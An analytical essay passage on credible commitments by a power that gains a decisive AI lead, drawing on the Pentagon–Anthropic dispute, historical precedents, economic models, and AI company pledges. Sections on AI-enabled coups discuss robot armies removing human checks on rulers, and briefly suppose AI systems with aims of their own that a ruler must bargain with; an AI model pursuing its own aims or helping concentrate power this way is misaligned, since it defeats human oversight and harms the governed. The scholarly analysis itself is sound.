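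These restrictions had very little force, since they were terms in a contract and Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon was using Claude nor switch it off. The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The government still wouldn't promise a domestic supplier to avoid these uses, so it seems unlikely to let a foreign country hold its chips or a machine cut off its electricity.

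However, Hegseth's main complaint was that a private company wanted a say in military decisions. The government might accept limits it chose for itself, especially in return for something it wanted. China could offer not to start a war, whereas Anthropic had nothing comparable. The Pentagon and Anthropic may also have been closer to agreement than their public statements suggested. The day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Anthropic revised contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

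The restrictions would have done little to reassure China even if the Pentagon had accepted them. They would have protected Americans from surveillance and kept people in charge of decisions to kill, but allowed cyberattacks on other countries.

The dispute also shows how hard it would be to verify a promise about AI. Michael justified the blacklisting partly by calling Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. But the Pentagon tests every Claude model before using it. If its officials still worry about what might be hidden inside, Chinese inspectors would have much more reason to worry about an American military system.

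American courts gave Anthropic some protection, but not the kind that would help a foreign rival. In August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech. It also said the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, so the ruling did not require the government to accept the two restrictions.

In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation the Pentagon had made under a different law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court had refused to suspend the designation in April, partly because it didn't want judges to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during an active military conflict. The case was still open in November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full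 court will probably rehear it. If judges are most reluctant to interfere during a war, a rival can't rely on them much to keep a war from escalating.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were left in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and by mid-1996 it had sent the last warheads to Russia.

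The memorandum contained no penalties. If someone questioned whether a country was keeping its promises, the signatories would consult. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the signatories would go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" instead of "guarantees" because they didn't want to imply that the United States would fight for Ukraine.

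Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. This case illustrates both of Patell and Guest's obstacles. Boris Yeltsin signed the memorandum, but Vladimir Putin was in charge when Russia broke it. Western sanctions after the annexation did not prevent the invasion. The sanctions that followed the invasion were much heavier, but Putin may not have expected them, in which case they could not have deterred him.

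The Russian promise did last for almost twenty years. That might have been long enough for a country using the time to catch up, but Ukraine had given up its warheads and was not building a replacement. A promise that eventually fails can still benefit a country that uses the period of restraint to develop its own AI or improve its defences, but a country that disarms in return for the promise needs it to last much longer.

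Ukraine might have given up the warheads even without the assurances. It couldn't launch the missiles at the time, experts disagree about how quickly it could have gained control of them, and it badly needed Western money. So the memorandum is better evidence that powerful countries break unenforced promises than that such promises persuade anyone to disarm.

### States that let a rival overtake them

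Governments don't always attack when they are falling behind. The political scientist Graham Allison counted sixteen cases in the past five centuries in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and twelve ended in war. Historians dispute his choice of cases, but some of the peaceful ones are instructive.

The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century. In the 1890s the United States demanded that Britain submit a border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and Britain eventually agreed. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to a share in any canal across Central America, and it later reduced its naval forces in the region. The United States had made no binding promise to leave Britain alone. But Britain was more worried about Germany, and it had little reason to think the Americans wanted to conquer it, even if Canada was exposed. In terms of Patell and Guest's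 model, being overtaken was not much worse than fighting. If a country would lose 10 from a war and 12 from domination, it should hold back even when it thinks domination is 83% likely.

Between 1989 and 1991 the Soviet Union let its allies in Eastern Europe leave and then broke up without fighting the West. Its economy was in crisis, but nobody could invade it because it had nuclear weapons. It also received some reassurance. In the 1990 treaty on German unification, Germany renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and agreed to limit its armed forces to 370,000 people, a limit that foreign governments could check fairly easily. In a related agreement, Germany paid billions of marks towards the withdrawal of Soviet troops. Russian leaders later complained that Western officials had also promised orally not to expand NATO eastward. Western governments deny this, and the treaty included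 no such commitment.

The United States, for its part, did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s.

In these cases the state losing its lead expected to survive. A country that still trusted its nuclear deterrent might tolerate an American lead in AI for the same reason, even without elaborate guarantees. A country that expected AI to defeat its deterrent would be in a worse position than Britain or the Soviet Union. Britain also had decades to observe how the United States used its growing power. If the lead in AI could become decisive within months, a rival would have seen little of the leader's behaviour when it had to decide whether to attack.

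## What commitments do for a power that is already dominant

Suppose one country has gained a lead that nobody can overturn, and its rivals did not attack while they still could. It no longer needs to reassure them, but its rulers might still have a motive to bind themselves, because they might depend on soldiers, taxpayers and lenders at home, or worry about who will rule after them. According to the argument that only rivals need commitments, a dominant country has no such motive because nobody can hurt it. It may be true that no foreign government can, but people at home might still be able to.

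### Supporters

A leader who wants to win or keep power needs people who will take risks for him. He can promise to reward them after he wins, but by then he needs them less. The economist Roger Myerson modeled this problem in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008).

His example is an island whose ruler collects 90 a year in revenue. A challenger appears about once every five years, and the ruler must defeat each one to stay in power. Both sides recruit captains, and the side with more captains is more likely to win. Fighting costs each captain 5, so he will fight only if he expects enough pay afterwards. Everyone discounts future income by 5% a year.

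Suppose every challenger brings 30 captains. To match them, the ruler has to pay 30 captains 2.5 a year each, which leaves him 15 of his 90. Allowing for the chance that he loses a later battle, this income is worth 100 to him. If he kept all 90 and faced the next challenger alone, he would certainly lose, but what he collected before then would be worth 360. The captains can work out in advance that he would gain more by not paying them, so none will fight for him.

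The ruler can solve the problem by giving his captains the power to remove him. Myerson imagines a court where the captains meet regularly, so that if the ruler cheats one of them, the others find out. If they would then depose him at once, he prefers to pay what he promised. A leader who is still seeking power is better off with a court that could depose him, because without one he could not raise an army.

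Letting captains talk to each other is not enough. In the same example, a court that can only refuse to help in the next battle is useless to a leader whose rivals have more than about 16 captains, compared with a limit of about 12 for a leader whose captains never communicate. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, similarly argues that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which makes them potential challengers.

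Myerson assumes that challengers keep coming. A "battle" in his model can be anything from the Battle of Hastings to a presidential election, so a country without foreign enemies might still have many battles. But if a serious challenger appeared only once every 500 years, his formula implies that a court that could only withhold its help would be useless against rivals with as few as four captains. If challengers stopped coming altogether, the captains could no longer punish the ruler by sitting out the next battle. His revenue would be worth 1,800 to him if he kept it all, and 300 if he kept paying his captains 75 a year. He would want to abolish the court, and he would keep his promise to the captains only if they could still remove him.

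Supporters therefore give a leader a strong reason to bind himself while he is gaining power, but a weak one afterwards. They also have little reason to protect anyone else, and Myerson points out that a ruler can cheat outsiders freely if his courtiers don't mind. A constitution that protects the whole population will restrain him only if his supporters would see a violation as a sign that he might cheat them too. That is more likely in an old democracy, where leaders have won their supporters' trust while obeying the constitution.

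But protections can spread beyond the people who first demanded them. Around 1160, after a civil war, Henry II of England had to assure former supporters of both sides that he would treat them equally. According to Myerson, English common law began to develop from this assurance, and later governments extended its protection to more of the population.

Ivan the Terrible and Stalin are hard for the theory to explain, because they terrorised their own courtiers and stayed in power. Myerson replies that a tyrant can spread so much suspicion that nobody dares to organise against him, but that his early supporters must have misjudged him. This is quite a large exception, because a leader who is about to become dominant needs to deceive his supporters only once.

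### Lenders and investors

English kings in the early seventeenth century often forced Londoners to lend them money. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 for one year at 10% interest. At the end of the year he paid the interest, refused to repay the loan and demanded that the lenders renew it. He paid no interest for the next several years, and the Crown did not repay the loan until 1628.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made the government's promises believable. Parliament replaced James II with William III and Mary II, and from then on the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament represented many wealthy people, who did not want the Crown to cheat its lenders. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new long-term loans. In 1694 the government invited the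 lenders behind one large loan to form the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's approval.

The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. Although William could no longer cheat his lenders, he could afford a major war against France.

Later historians and economists have questioned how much of this was due to the constitution. Sussman and Yafeh, in a reply also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, find that the extra interest Britain paid because lenders thought it risky stayed high after 1688, and even rose for some decades. For much of the eighteenth century, interest rates rose and fell with wars and political instability. Woodruff (2010) reports another objection, by the political scientist David Stasavage, that rules preventing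 a government from cancelling its debts don't ensure that it can raise enough tax to pay them. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* considers whether the settlement caused the political changes of the period or summed up changes that had already happened.

This suggests that a dominant power shouldn't expect cheap loans soon after it adopts a constitution, though it doesn't refute the idea that a ruler can borrow more if he can't cheat.

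The English case also depends on England not being dominant, since William needed the money to fight a powerful enemy. North and Weingast explain that concern for their reputation often failed to keep kings honest, because a king who might lose his throne in a war cared little about whether he could borrow in ten years' time. A dominant power would not face such wars. It would need fewer emergency loans and be less tempted to default on them, so its reputation might be enough to reassure lenders.

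A dominant power might still want people to invest. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and will then be worth 150. If the ruler could bind himself to take only 20 in tax, the owner would gain 30 and the ruler 20. If he can't, he will be tempted to seize the whole factory, so nobody builds it and he gets nothing. *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization* (Myerson, 2008) examines a trade-off that rulers face here. Allowing more political freedom can make investors less afraid and so bring in more revenue, but it also makes the ruler more likely to lose power. A ruler who already had all the revenue he wanted might not take that risk.

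### A monopolist that competes with itself

A seller with no competitors can also lose money because it can't bind itself. In *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), the economist Ronald Coase proposed that a monopolist selling a durable good may have much less power over its price than expected.

Suppose a company is the only seller of a machine that lasts forever and costs nothing to make. Half of its many potential customers value the machine at 10, and the other half value it at 4. Nobody needs more than one. If the company could hold its price at 10 forever, it would sell only to the first group and earn 10 for every two potential customers.

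But after the company had sold to everyone willing to pay 10, it would want to cut the price to 4 and sell to the rest. Patient customers in the first group can foresee the cut, so they wait for it. The company ends up selling to everyone at 4 and earns 8 per pair. It would earn 2 more per pair by giving up its freedom to cut the price.

Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson, in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly And the Coase Conjecture*, observe that a monopolist normally can't sign a contract that sets a minimum for its future prices, and that its customers know this.

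The large number of customers matters. If there were only one of each type, the customer who valued the machine at 10 would know that the company had no reason to cut its price until she bought one, so she might as well buy it now. *Coase versus Pacman* (von der Fehr and Kuhn, 1995) shows that with a limited number of customers, a sufficiently patient seller can charge each of them the full value, which would earn it 14 here. If prices also have to be in whole pennies, many outcomes are possible.

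Coase's original example was someone who owned all the land in the United States, according to *Capacity Choice Counters Coase Conjecture* (McAfee and Wiseman, 2008). A dominant power that claimed every asteroid in the solar system would be in a similar position if it wanted to sell mining rights. Buyers would pay less for an asteroid this year if they expected it to sell thousands more next year. The dominant power might do better to rent the asteroids out, since cutting the rent later would reduce its income from the ones it had already rented. It could also build only a few of the ships that miners need to reach them. McAfee and Wiseman find that, under a standard assumption about demand, a monopolist that limits its production capacity can keep at least 29.8% of the full monopoly profit.

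However, Coase's monopolist can't force anyone to buy, whereas a dominant power could often take what it wanted. It has a problem like the monopolist's only if other people have something it can't easily take, such as information. Suppose some rebels have buried weapons, and the government offers them an amnesty if they reveal where. Once the government has the weapons, it would rather put the rebels in prison. They expect this, so they say nothing, and the government has to keep searching. It would be better off if it could bind itself to honour the amnesty, even though the rebels have no hope of defeating it.

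### Fear of one's own successors

A ruler might want to bind himself even if he needed nothing from anybody. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self.

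Parfit accepts that someone of sound mind can normally release another person from a promise made to him. A general might order his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order, but if he then tells them to retreat, they should obey. The Russian's wife can reasonably refuse her middle-aged husband only if she thinks that, in some sense, she made her promise to someone else.

Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning also undermines the document. If the older man is a different self, the younger one gave away land that would belong to somebody else, and Parfit himself says that one person's promise cannot bind another. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed after twenty years, so her promise may no longer bind her.

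Both sides of this dispute have a stronger case when a state makes the promise, because its founders and their successors really are different people. Dead founders can't release anyone from a promise, but it is also harder to see what right they had to bind people who never agreed. This doubt probably wouldn't stop most rulers from binding their successors. The Russian's motive is what matters here, and it doesn't depend on a rival, a creditor or an army.

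Most rulers have more reason to worry about their successor than about old age. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age. Both can be true because most dictators lose power for other reasons before old age matters. But a ruler who was safe from coups and invasions would have much more reason to worry about death.

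He might try to avoid having successors. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AI system to imitate him closely, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. These copies might still change their minds over the centuries, as the young Russian feared he himself would. MacAskill suggests, though, that people may one day be able to choose their own beliefs precisely. A religious zealot could then ensure that no evidence would ever weaken his faith.

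Factions within a dominant country have a different reason to fear the future. Suppose there are two, and whichever is in power takes 90 of the country's 100 units of resources, leaving 10 for the other. If each expects to be in power half the time and has the logarithmic utility described earlier, it values its prospects the same as a steady 30 units. Both would therefore prefer a permanent even split, which gives each 50. This resembles the bargain that two great powers might make before a race to superintelligence, and it fails in a similar way. Once a faction expects to be in power more than about 73% of the time, it would rather compete for power than accept the split.

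### When machines replace people

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without many other people's help, because AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. The 80,000 Hours podcast presents a broader version of Davidson's argument, that democracy could flourish after the Industrial Revolution because countries needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology and stay competitive, and that AI may reverse this.

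Suppose the ruler of Myerson's island replaces his captains with robots that cost 10 a year to run. He now keeps 80 instead of 15, and he doesn't have to promise the robots anything. If they are strong enough to protect him from his former captains, the court can no longer depose him.

The captains might see this coming. The officers and engineers who install the robots may be the last people the leader needs, so they have good reason to demand a guarantee that outlasts his need for them. For example, they could insist that the robots obey major orders only if several officers or engineers approve. But a leader may need only a handful of engineers, and he could bribe each of them to betray the others. Even if the guarantee held, it would protect those few engineers and do little for everyone else.

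The ruler may also come to depend on the AI systems. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out in a comment that someone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it. If the AI systems had aims of their own, the ruler might have to bargain with them, and he would then have as much trouble getting them to believe his promises as Myerson's ruler has with his captains. He would have no need to bargain if they obeyed him completely.

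Lenders have lost their protection in this way before. North and Weingast mention that Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a religious order, in similar circumstances. Both kings generally had reason to repay their debts, but that reason weakened when they found a more plentiful source of money. A government that owned automated mines, power stations and factories would have little need for private lenders or investors and could operate without taxes.

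Oil provides a partial precedent. Governments that live mainly on oil revenue need little from taxpayers, and many of them are autocracies. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Political commitments can therefore survive after a government stops needing its citizens' money, at least if they are well established by then. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to serve as police officers, soldiers and judges, whereas a fully automated state would not need people to do these jobs.

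Coase's problem would shrink too, because few people would have anything the ruler wanted to buy. The government might still need to offer amnesties to people with secrets, but good enough surveillance would let it find the buried weapons itself. Some rulers might also value freely given loyalty or admiration, which they can't get by force, and this would give them a reason to make promises people could believe. But they might accept admirers they had designed instead.

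Whether factions would still want to bind each other depends on who controls the robot army. If one faction commands all of it, that faction can expect to stay in power and has no reason to share it. If each commands part of the army, or the robots obey only joint orders, neither can be sure of winning, and both may still want a permanent settlement.

Rulers would still fear their own successors after full automation, perhaps even more than before. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that AI systems could think and invent much faster than people, so a single year might bring as much upheaval as several decades do now. Rulers might have to make their institutions far more stable just to stay safe for the rest of their natural lives. They would also be rich enough to do this without giving up much else, and making the same institutions last for many more centuries might then cost little extra.

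A dominant power can therefore have a reason to bind itself even when outsiders can't threaten it and it doesn't need its own people. But unlike a promise to captains or lenders, this kind of commitment doesn't have to offer anyone else anything. The young Russian wanted to make sure the peasants got his land, but a conservative heir could have used the same sort of document to make sure they never did. People under an automated state can count on such a commitment to protect them only if the state's founders cared about them, or if others had enough power to insist on it before the state was automated.

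## Promises to share benefits and promises to share power

Other people can ask a future dominant power for a share of its wealth or some of its control while it still needs their cooperation. *Benefit-sharing* means giving others goods, money or services while keeping control of what produces them. *Power-sharing* means giving others control that the giver can't easily take back, such as votes, vetoes, weapons or computing capacity. A country that pays its neighbours a tenth of what its automated factories earn is sharing benefits, because it can stop paying at any time. It would be sharing power if it gave them a tenth of the factories and the means to defend them.

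### Who controls the asset afterwards

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the US government might share gains from AI with other countries, counts a gift as power-sharing rather than benefit-sharing if it significantly changes the balance of power between giver and recipient. The essay acknowledges that the line is blurry, because a very large, irrevocable gift of money also makes the recipient more powerful. It is often easier to determine who could take the asset back than to judge how the gift affects the balance of power.

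If the United States lets another country run programs in an American data centre over the internet, it is sharing benefits, however valuable the access, because it can cut the connection at any moment. Shipping the chips abroad is sharing power, unless Americans can disable them remotely. A copy of a model's weights is harder to classify, because nobody can recall it but it loses much of its value once the giver has a better model.

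Shares in a company can give their owner money, control or both. A share without a vote entitles its owner only to part of the profits. Someone with 26% of the votes will lose every ordinary ballot if the other owners stick together, but can block any change that needs 75%. Board seats also differ in how much control they give. One director out of nine hears what the company is planning and can object, but the other eight can ignore her. The right to appoint five of the nine gives its holder control, provided nobody else can dismiss them.

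### Why elites extended the vote

In the nineteenth century, the rich men who governed Britain gave the vote to poorer men, who were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2000) argues that the rich did this to prevent a revolution, and that promising money instead would not have worked because nobody would have believed the promise.

In their model, the poor can revolt only in some periods. In those periods, the elite can offer payments or the vote, and the poor then decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy.

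Suppose workers can organise a revolt in only one year out of four, perhaps because a revolt requires a slump or a lost war. The elite can pay them at most 10 a year, and a revolt would get them 6 a year. When a revolt is possible, the elite offers to pay 10 every year from now on. The workers know that it will have no reason to pay in the other years, so they expect 10 in one year out of four, an average of 2.5. That is less than 6, so they revolt. If they have the vote, they can set taxes themselves and collect 10 every year. The elite would much rather pay 2.5 than 10, but it gives the workers the vote because it would lose everything in a revolt.

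Oddly, better-organised workers are less likely to get the vote. If workers could revolt in three years out of four, the payments would average 7.5, and the workers would accept them. With these numbers, the elite has to share power only if workers can revolt in fewer than 60% of years. (This calculation treats all years alike, whereas people in the full model care more about earlier ones.) Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, built a welfare state without giving workers real control of the government, while Britain and France extended the vote.

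Part of their British evidence is that years of riots came before the Reform Act of 1832, and a riot in Hyde Park came a year before the Act of 1867. They also quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, as saying "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

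### If the threat disappears for good

Now suppose the workers can revolt this year, but next year the elite will have an unbeatable robot army. The promised payments are worth 10 this year and nothing afterwards. The vote is still worth 10 a year, but only because Acemoglu and Robinson assume the elite can't take it back. They defend this assumption by saying that people are hard to exclude from politics once they have the vote and have formed parties. Much of that difficulty comes from what those people could do in response, and a robot army would remove most of it. The elite could cancel elections, or hold them and ignore the results.

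So the workers need to know how secure the vote is. If they value each year 5% less than the one before, a permanent vote is worth 200 to them and a revolt is worth 120. If the elite has a 10% chance of cancelling the vote each year, the vote is worth about 69, and they should revolt while they can. They should accept the vote only if they think the chance of cancellation is below about 3.5% a year. To get the chance that low, they might demand that the robots obey major orders only when an elected assembly approves them.

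Governments have taken the vote back before. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup in 1851, as Acemoglu and Robinson themselves mention. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, they point to many military coups in Latin America that were meant to reduce redistribution. In another paper, they consider repression as an alternative to democracy. A robot army would make repression cheaper.

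Other researchers doubt that the model describes what happened in the nineteenth century. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misinterpret Grey's statements, and points out errors in how they present their evidence. University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* reports research showing that states lacked the means to collect redistributive taxes before they extended the vote. If so, the model's temporary payments may not have been possible. Acemoglu and Robinson also corrected their first proposition, which states when an elite will share power instead of making payments. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction.

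Evidence from Russia is mixed. In the 1860s the tsar's government set up new local assemblies and gave peasants some of the seats. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2016) finds that peasants got less representation in districts where they had rebelled more often. This fits the model's odd prediction about well-organised workers. But the pattern of later redistribution does not fit the idea that representation worked as a commitment.

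Acemoglu and Robinson discuss three other explanations for the spread of the vote: the elite's values changed, rival factions wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform. They accept that these probably played a part, especially in extending the vote to women. This precedent is somewhat hopeful for people living under a dominant power, because it suggests that rulers sometimes share power with people who are unlikely to overthrow them.

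### The Windfall Clause

AI companies have promised to share both benefits and power. Their record shows how such promises fare under competition and the law, but none of these companies is dominant, so it doesn't show what a company would do if nobody could stop it.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. A full report followed in 2020. In the 2019 version, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's yearly output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. A company that made $5 trillion in a year when world output was $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profits.

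Companies would sign while such profits still seem unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year by 2060. They estimate that a pledge to then pay $488 billion every year forever would have an expected cost of about $650 million in today's terms, roughly 60% more than the biggest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. American courts generally judge such decisions by what managers knew at the time, so the pledge should be legal even if the payments later turn out to be enormous.

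A pledge might also make the race to build advanced AI less dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models companies that compete for a large prize and risk a disaster in doing so. If every company pledges 30% of the prize, the winner keeps only 70%, so each has less to gain from neglecting safety. Companies will be less willing to sign if the money would go to causes they dislike.

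By the time payment is due, though, the company knows it has won, and it still controls the AI and the money. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies might use accounting tricks or refuse to pay. They think careful drafting and monitoring could help with the tricks, but that the clause alone probably can't stop a company that deliberately breaks its word. A court could enforce the contract if the company were weaker than the state. No leading AI company is known to have signed one, so nobody has yet had to pay under the clause.

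### What became of OpenAI's promises

OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it was a nonprofit setting up a business that could take money from investors. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains that OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap had fallen to single digits. In 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise over time.

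OpenAI and its investors could change the cap without asking the public, who were meant to benefit from it. In October 2025, when OpenAI needed far more money than its early backers had provided, it abandoned the cap and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and a warrant for more shares if the company's value reaches a set level.

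The nonprofit loses most from exchanging the caps for a stake if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable. Suppose the caps had limited all investors together to $200 billion, an invented figure. If the company were worth $250 billion, the nonprofit would receive $50 billion under the caps and $65 billion from a 26% stake. If it were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $9.8 trillion under the caps but $2.6 trillion from its stake, plus whatever the warrant added. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

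The Foundation still became very wealthy, holding about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or $1 for every $4,000 it held, though shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell quickly. Its giving has since sped up. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), said in December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had already paid out several hundred million.

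The restructuring also made the Foundation's control of the company independent of its financial stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that the Foundation controls the company's board through a special share called Class N, so it could sell its entire 26% stake and stay in charge. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), only the Foundation's board can decide to give up this share. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by critics of the restructuring, adds that the Foundation can stop the release of a model. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, though others can also fire them.

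This is a strong form of power-sharing on paper, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring. The agreement with California required one more independent director within a year, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. The workers in Acemoglu and Robinson's model would probably not have called off a revolution in exchange for an assembly in which the elite held nine of the 11 seats. The public's best protection is probably the Attorney General, who approved the restructuring with conditions and, Bracy writes, was investigating OpenAI in July 2026.

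OpenAI made its most unusual promise in its 2018 Charter, and keeping it would have meant giving up more than money. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival qualified, so it could avoid keeping the promise without openly breaking it.

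In 2018 OpenAI was a small nonprofit and had little to lose by making this promise to step aside. By April 2026 it was competing with Anthropic, which was worth $800 billion according to Desmarais (2026) in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Desmarais points out that the new principles OpenAI published that month don't mention stepping aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with other AI projects on safety problems before going further. He also reserves the right to change the principles, and promises to be open about when and why.

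OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the Charter, which remains on its website. The agreement with California requires the new company to publish it, but publication does not show that OpenAI will keep its promises. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. This is some cooperation, but far less than ceasing to compete with them.

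A related safeguard seems to have ended in the same month that the new principles came out. For years, under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traced the clause's history and concluded that it appeared to end on 27 April. The clause might have kept one large investor from profiting from AGI at everyone else's expense, but the two companies could drop it by agreement.

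### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to give control to people with no financial stake in the company. In 2023 it described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees would choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority, as well as their own successors. This is power-sharing because neither the chief executive nor any single investor can dismiss the trustees.

But Anthropic also said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. How well the trust is protected therefore depends on the size of the supermajority and on who owns the shares. If a change needed 85% of the votes, for example, founders with 16% could choose whether to block it.

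The stockholders would be most tempted to use this power if the trust's directors wanted to hold back a very profitable model. The delays of November 2026 didn't test the arrangement, because Anthropic's own chief executive announced them. A stock market listing might make such a conflict more likely by bringing in investors who care less about the company's mission. Curry (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay* that OpenAI ruled out a listing in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, which could give Anthropic more room to pursue its own listing.

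### Public funds and gifts to other countries

Governments could share the gains from AI without relying on companies' promises. In a 2021 essay, Altman proposed that large American companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares, into a fund that would pay every adult citizen. *Our principles* says only that governments may need to consider "new economic models".

Alaska has a smaller version. The state saves part of its oil revenue in a fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend from it since 1982. The state constitution protects the money in the fund but not the dividend. When oil prices fell and the state ran a large deficit in 2016, the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Alaskans could vote against him, and he did not win another term. Citizens of a country with a robot army and no real elections could not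 vote out a leader who cut their payments. If such a country's fund held voting shares in AI companies, whoever ran the fund would control those votes, so the fund might even make an autocrat stronger.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could offer other countries money, defensive technology or supervised use of its best models, perhaps to get them to join a coalition for safe AI development. The United States could make these offers believable by building a record of keeping smaller promises, accepting inspections, or putting valuable assets in escrow. The two sides could also proceed in stages. China might pause its most advanced AI work but keep its chips and laboratories, so it could resume if the United States stopped delivering what it had promised.

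In that arrangement, China's best guarantee is the chips it keeps, which would protect it for as long as it could still catch up after restarting its programme. Since all these methods may fail when one side is close to a decisive advantage, the essay suggests that China might refuse to give up its programme for benefits alone and demand a share of power.

### Agreements that no longer fit

Even a leader who wants to keep an old promise might not know how. Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the Windfall Clause, argues that it is hard to write agreements before advanced AI arrives that will still make sense afterwards. The parties don't know which future they will get, they can't list all the possibilities, and some may be very unfamiliar. He compares the parties to someone who signs a long lease on a neon sign just before a war in which the government might ban lights at night.

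The Windfall Clause itself could fail this way, because the payments it requires depend on profits. A company whose robots built everything it wanted might sell very little and report almost no profit while controlling much of the world's industry. It would owe nothing, despite having the kind of windfall the clause was meant to share.

O'Keefe's solution is for the parties to leave some decisions until later but agree in advance to be bound by them. They might agree to share "a fair part of the gains" and let an arbitrator decide what that means. They might also agree to renegotiate if circumstances change greatly. Contract law already has tools like these.

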